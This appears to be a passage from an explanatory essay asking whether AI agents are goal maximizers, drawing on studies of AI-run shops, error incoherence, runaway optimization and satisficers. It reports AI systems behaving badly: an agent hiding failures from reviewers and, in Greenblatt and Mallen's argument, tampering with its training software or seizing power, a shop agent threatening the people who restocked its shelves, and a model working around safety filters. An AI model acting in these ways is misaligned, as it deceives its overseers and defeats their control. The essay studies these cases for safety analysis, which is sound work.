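Hägele and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, 5,700 general knowledge questions and 500 software repairs, scored by the tests each repair passed. They also asked safety questions, such as how a model would respond to a plan to disconnect it. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question, and for multiple-choice questions they used an equivalent formula for probabilities.

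The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance, partly because hard questions take longer. But when the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently on nearly every attempt.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Compared with those of smaller models, their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue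 it consistently. The researchers predict that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

However, error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance and the rest of the error both shrink. If total error falls from 10 to 2 and the part due to variance falls from 4 to 1.2, error-incoherence rises from 40 to 60 percent. Variance is also often easier to reduce than the rest of the error. Averaging 32 independent answers cuts it to about a thirty-second of its original size, and the researchers expect other kinds of error correction to help too. An agent can't average actions it has already taken, but a reviewer may catch some of its mistakes in time.

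The tasks in these experiments had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models were trained toward the right target. They worry that if developers train a model toward a badly chosen target, the resulting bias will come to dominate as other errors shrink. Many defenders of the maximizer picture share this worry.

Agents that pursue goals weakly also mostly err in the same direction. Nearly all of Claudius's discount mistakes favored the customer, and Gemini 3.7 Flash ended all its incomplete BABA-Bench runs early. *The Hot Mess of AI*, which is about inconsistent errors, therefore gives critics a separate reason to doubt the maximizer picture but doesn't explain the lax agents they usually cite.

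### A bad chess player can still want to win

A maximizer with poor judgment can try as hard as possible to make money and still lose it, so a loss is weak evidence about an agent's goal. Lack of skill or information accounts for Mona's 120 eggs and for part of what Claudius lost on metal cubes. These cases should count as almost no evidence against the maximizer picture.

Even an unskilled maximizer would take the opportunities it noticed, and would make a check that had no downside once it realized the check would help. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each once and built poor towers. According to one of its users, Opus 4.6 often identified the right solution to a design problem and rejected it for a superficial one that took longer. Lack of skill doesn't explain these choices well, but only a small group of cases is like this,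 and most of the famous stories about AI-run shops aren't in it.

### Approval as the real goal

The maximizer picture is about the goal an AI actually has, which may differ from the one in its instructions. An agent that wanted as much approval as possible would pursue it hard by handing out free cubes, and would run a shop badly as a result. The Happy Hour agent, which began each message with scores for trust and business, may have been close to this kind of agent.

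Defenders of the maximizer picture could raise this objection against any evidence if they chose the goal after seeing the behavior. For example, an agent that sells one mug and closes the shop perfectly maximizes the goal of doing exactly that. So anyone who thinks Claudius was maximizing approval needs to say what else an agent maximizing approval would do.

If Claudius had been maximizing approval, it would presumably have found the Irn-Bru for the customer who wanted it. It wouldn't have threatened to replace the people who restocked its shelves, and it would have looked for more people to please. Claudius mostly waited for people to write to it and then gave way, which suggests a habit of yielding to whoever is present. Researchers could test for approval maximization by giving an agent an easy, unlimited source of approval, such as a tool that sends small gifts to strangers and returns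 their thanks. An approval maximizer would keep using the tool for as long as the thanks kept coming.

### How seeking apparent success could become dangerous

Greenblatt thinks his agents were drawn toward another unintended goal, appearing successful. An appendix to his essay, mostly written by his colleague Alex Mallen, argues that this tendency could eventually lead an AI to take over, even though it makes today's agents look lazy.

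At present, an agent can make its work look better by leaving a failure out of its report. If a much more capable agent cared about looking successful in general, both now and in the future, anyone who might check its work and find the omission would be an obstacle. Its most reliable way to keep looking successful might be to control the people and records that determine how its work looks. Such an agent would have a reason to seize power even if it didn't care about the task itself.

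Greenblatt and Mallen think that commercial training could push AI in this direction. Companies may train agents on real customers' tasks, partly to make them less sloppy. Such training rewards real-world results, which include not being caught taking a shortcut. An agent could learn to look further ahead and hide its shortcuts better, or even to tamper with the software that trains it. Companies could also train AIs to report suspicious behavior, but according to the appendix, people might receive many such reports and still be unable to fix the cause.

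Two other routes don't require an agent to start out with such ambitions. Its motives might change while it is in use, until they concern the distant future. Or, hoping for a reward, it might help another AI or a person take power.

The argument shows that an agent can neglect its assigned goal and still be dangerous, but it doesn't describe the agents of 2026. Greenblatt attributes most of their behavior to a jumble of habits, and their ready admissions don't fit an agent devoted to looking successful. For the argument to apply, the habits would have to combine into a lasting goal, and nobody knows how likely that is.

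Greenblatt also worries about a risk that doesn't involve ambition. AI companies expect to hand over much of their safety research to AI. If that research is sloppy but looks convincing, people may rely on it and fail to stop a later, more dangerous system.

### AI that nobody has built yet

The maximizer picture was always mainly about AI far more capable than a chatbot running a shop. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, discuss lazy AI in *Can we just make it lazy?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies won't want lazy AI because customers won't pay for it, and that a company that did want it would fail because nobody knows how to give an AI any goal that would reliably persist once the AI became superintelligent.

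*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* argues that lasting laziness is an especially hard target because "Push on reality in the following direction" is a simple and stable structure for an agent's planning, and a lazy agent needs a more complicated one. A lazy agent has to push a little but not too much, without building anything else that pushes harder or going to great lengths to get the amount of pushing exactly right. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips fails on the last point if it keeps recounting them.

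The evidence about commercial pressure supports Yudkowsky and Soares. Anthropic's engineers treated the early stopping of Sonnet 4.5 as a fault, and it was gone in Opus 4.5. The best scores on Vending-Bench doubled within a year. Evidence about the structure of planning is harder to find. Today's agents often make only a limited effort, though nobody designed them to, so laziness is evidently easy to get in systems of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that they mean laziness that lasts as an AI becomes more capable, and the laziness of particular Claude models has sometimes disappeared in the next release.

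The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that present language models look friendly, but thinks this is weak evidence about later AI. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), a fictional optimist asks whether he really expects a superintelligence "happy to lie, cheat, and steal", despite all the evidence from humans and language models. He does, unless somebody invents new techniques to prevent it. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* began with the interviewer's surprise that Claude Code had become so capable while remaining friendly. Byrnes expects the next generation of AI to be qualitatively different and to work more like a brain. The interview describes the later stages of a language model's training as only a "thin layer" of consequentialism, which means choosing actions by their results.

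If Byrnes is right, lax goal pursuit by language models is little or no evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, because the two belong to different generations of AI. But this reason for dismissing the generous shopkeepers also applies to some favorite evidence for the maximizer picture, since the simulated traders that lied to suppliers and fixed prices were language models too.

### Satisficers that turn into maximizers

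Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that even if a future AI starts out as a satisficer, it might not stay one. His satisficer can stop once its expected score reaches a set level. If the level is nine paperclips, a 90 percent probability of having made ten is enough, since 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Now suppose the agent can rewrite its own program. Since a satisficer sometimes passes up the best option, putting a maximizer in charge never lowers the expected score:

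expected score with a maximizer ≥ expected score with a satisficer.

If the satisficer's task is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, then becoming a maximizer is an easy way to get a good enough result. Its rule doesn't penalize this, because it accepts any option that is good enough.

A reader of Armstrong's post supplied an example in which the satisficer has to change. Sally, who needs an expected score of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss her expected score is

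½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is too low. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten, and her expected score would be

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

So she turns herself into a maximizer before the show begins.

Other readers found gaps in the argument. A satisficer that already expects to reach its level has no reason to change. Sally could also decide in advance to refuse the nine paperclips, without rewriting anything, although she would then already be acting like a maximizer for the length of the show. A satisficer might also avoid drastic steps because they would provoke opposition that makes success less likely.

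GPT-5.6 Sol, the shopping agent that most resembled a satisficer, could reach its satisfactory level by buying an adequate product from the first page, which is much easier than rewriting itself. Armstrong's argument matters more when a goal is hard to reach directly and it is easy to create something that maximizes, such as a helper. Suppose a lazy agent has to find 100 subscribers for a newsletter. It might write a short program that emails everyone it can find, start it, and consider the job done. The program would keep sending emails after the hundredth person subscribed, even though the agent had stopped.

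### Bounded goals that ran away

Some language models have overshot goals that clearly had an upper limit. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, on simple tasks inspired by biology and economics. In one kind of task, the model had to keep a level close to a target while random events pushed the level up and down, much as a body regulates its temperature. After each step, the software reported a reward that penalized overshooting as much as undershooting. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt.

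With one level to regulate, both models largely succeeded, so they could understand the idea of having enough. With two levels, they often did well for a while and then lost control of one. In one attempt, GPT-4o mini was already about 300 units above one of its targets at step 30, when the right amount to add was zero. It added 15 units at the next step, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at a time and was almost 11,000 units over the target.

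In another task, the model divided ten units between two goals at every step. Each goal brought less and less reward as its total grew, so a balanced split was best. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one attempt with fairly even splits but gave everything to the first goal from step 11, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint to keep the goals balanced helped considerably, though GPT-4o mini still ended one attempt with totals of 125 and 1,105.

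Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that language models appear bounded but tend toward maximizing one quantity without limit. The models' context windows were far from full, so running out of memory doesn't explain the failures. If the conclusion is right, critics of the maximizer picture have misread the lax agents, and an agent that seems to settle for little may start maximizing without limit later in a long task.

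However, the models weren't maximizing the reward they were shown. A maximizer of that reward would have kept both levels on target, and every unit GPT-4o mini added lowered its reward. Its additions of 15, 20 and 25 also look like the continuation of a number series. The researchers suggest this as a possible cause and call it "self-imitation drift", in which a model copies its own recent actions instead of going back to its instructions. They could test this by beginning an attempt with a record of steadily shrinking amounts. A model that imitates itself should continue the decline, while one that leans toward unlimited growth should reverse it.

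The published examples also don't show how common the failures are. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post the researchers wrote with Shruti Datta Gupta about the same experiments, reports that some attempts succeeded to the end. It leaves open whether the failures reflect a lack of ability or a tendency. The examples do establish that giving a model a bounded goal doesn't guarantee bounded behavior.

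Newer models show other forms of excessive goal pursuit, and some agents break rules to finish their tasks. Mythos 5.1, for example, occasionally worked around safety filters.

### How far one episode should move a belief

How much a lax episode matters depends on how surprising it would be if the maximizer picture were true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes this exact:

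odds after = odds before × (chance of the episode if the claim is true ÷ chance of the episode if the claim is false).

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose someone initially gives each claim in the table a 50% chance of being true, then learns that an agent sold a metal cube below cost.

| Claim | What happened | Chance if true | Chance if false | Belief afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
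| This agent maximizes profit | It didn't know the cost | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| This agent maximizes profit | It had just looked up the cost | 2% | 40% | 5% |
| Far more capable AI will maximize | Either of these | 50% | 60% | 45% |

In the first row, multiplying even odds by 20 ÷ 60 gives odds of one to three, or a belief of 25 percent. The belief falls much further in the second row because the sale is much harder to explain as profit maximization once the cost is known.

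The last row hardly changes, because people who expect dangerous maximizers in the future don't expect today's chatbots to be good at running shops. Someone who thinks future AI will be a larger version of today's should set the two probabilities further apart, and will learn more from the episode. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Byrnes is over these two numbers.

Twenty discounts from one model in one shop probably have the same cause. After the first, the others are likely whether or not future AI will maximize, so they add very little evidence. Applying the last row's ratio once for each discount would therefore lower the belief too far, from 50 percent to below 3 percent. A lax episode from a different company's model, on a different kind of task, is stronger evidence than another free cube from Claudius.

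### Three claims that are easy to confuse

In its broadest version, the picture is that any AI pursuing a goal must maximize it. A single clear exception is enough to refute this, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is one. It worked toward a tall tower, recognized that it could make a taller one without giving anything up, and didn't do so. It is less clear who believes the broad version. In the LessWrong discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, readers argue over whether Amodei attacked a position that the pessimists don't hold, and at least one defends him. Bostrom himself claims only that, under certain conditions, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue instrumental goals.

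A narrower claim is that the agents of 2025 and 2026 are maximizers. The evidence counts strongly against the idea that they maximize the goals in their instructions, at least where an agent had the ability and information and could easily have done more. It counts less strongly against the idea that they maximize something else, though neither approval nor apparent success fits the records well as a single goal. The best simulated traders did keep trying to make more money all year, but they had been told to, so they may only have been following instructions.

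Weak pursuit in present agents has little bearing on the claim that matters most for safety, which is that far more capable AI will maximize. The trend from model to model is more informative, but it is easy to misread. Newer agents are more persistent, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect from commercial pressure, but persistence isn't the same as maximizing. An agent that builds and tests all 200 features on a list and then stops has been diligent in pursuing a bounded goal. Better evidence would come from giving increasingly capable agents a modest goal, such as earning $100, along with easy ways to earn far more. If they still stopped at about $100 as their abilities grew, even when they had no reason to suspect a test, that would be real evidence against the claim. If the more capable ones kept going, the lax pursuit seen in today's shopkeeping agents would offer little reassurance.
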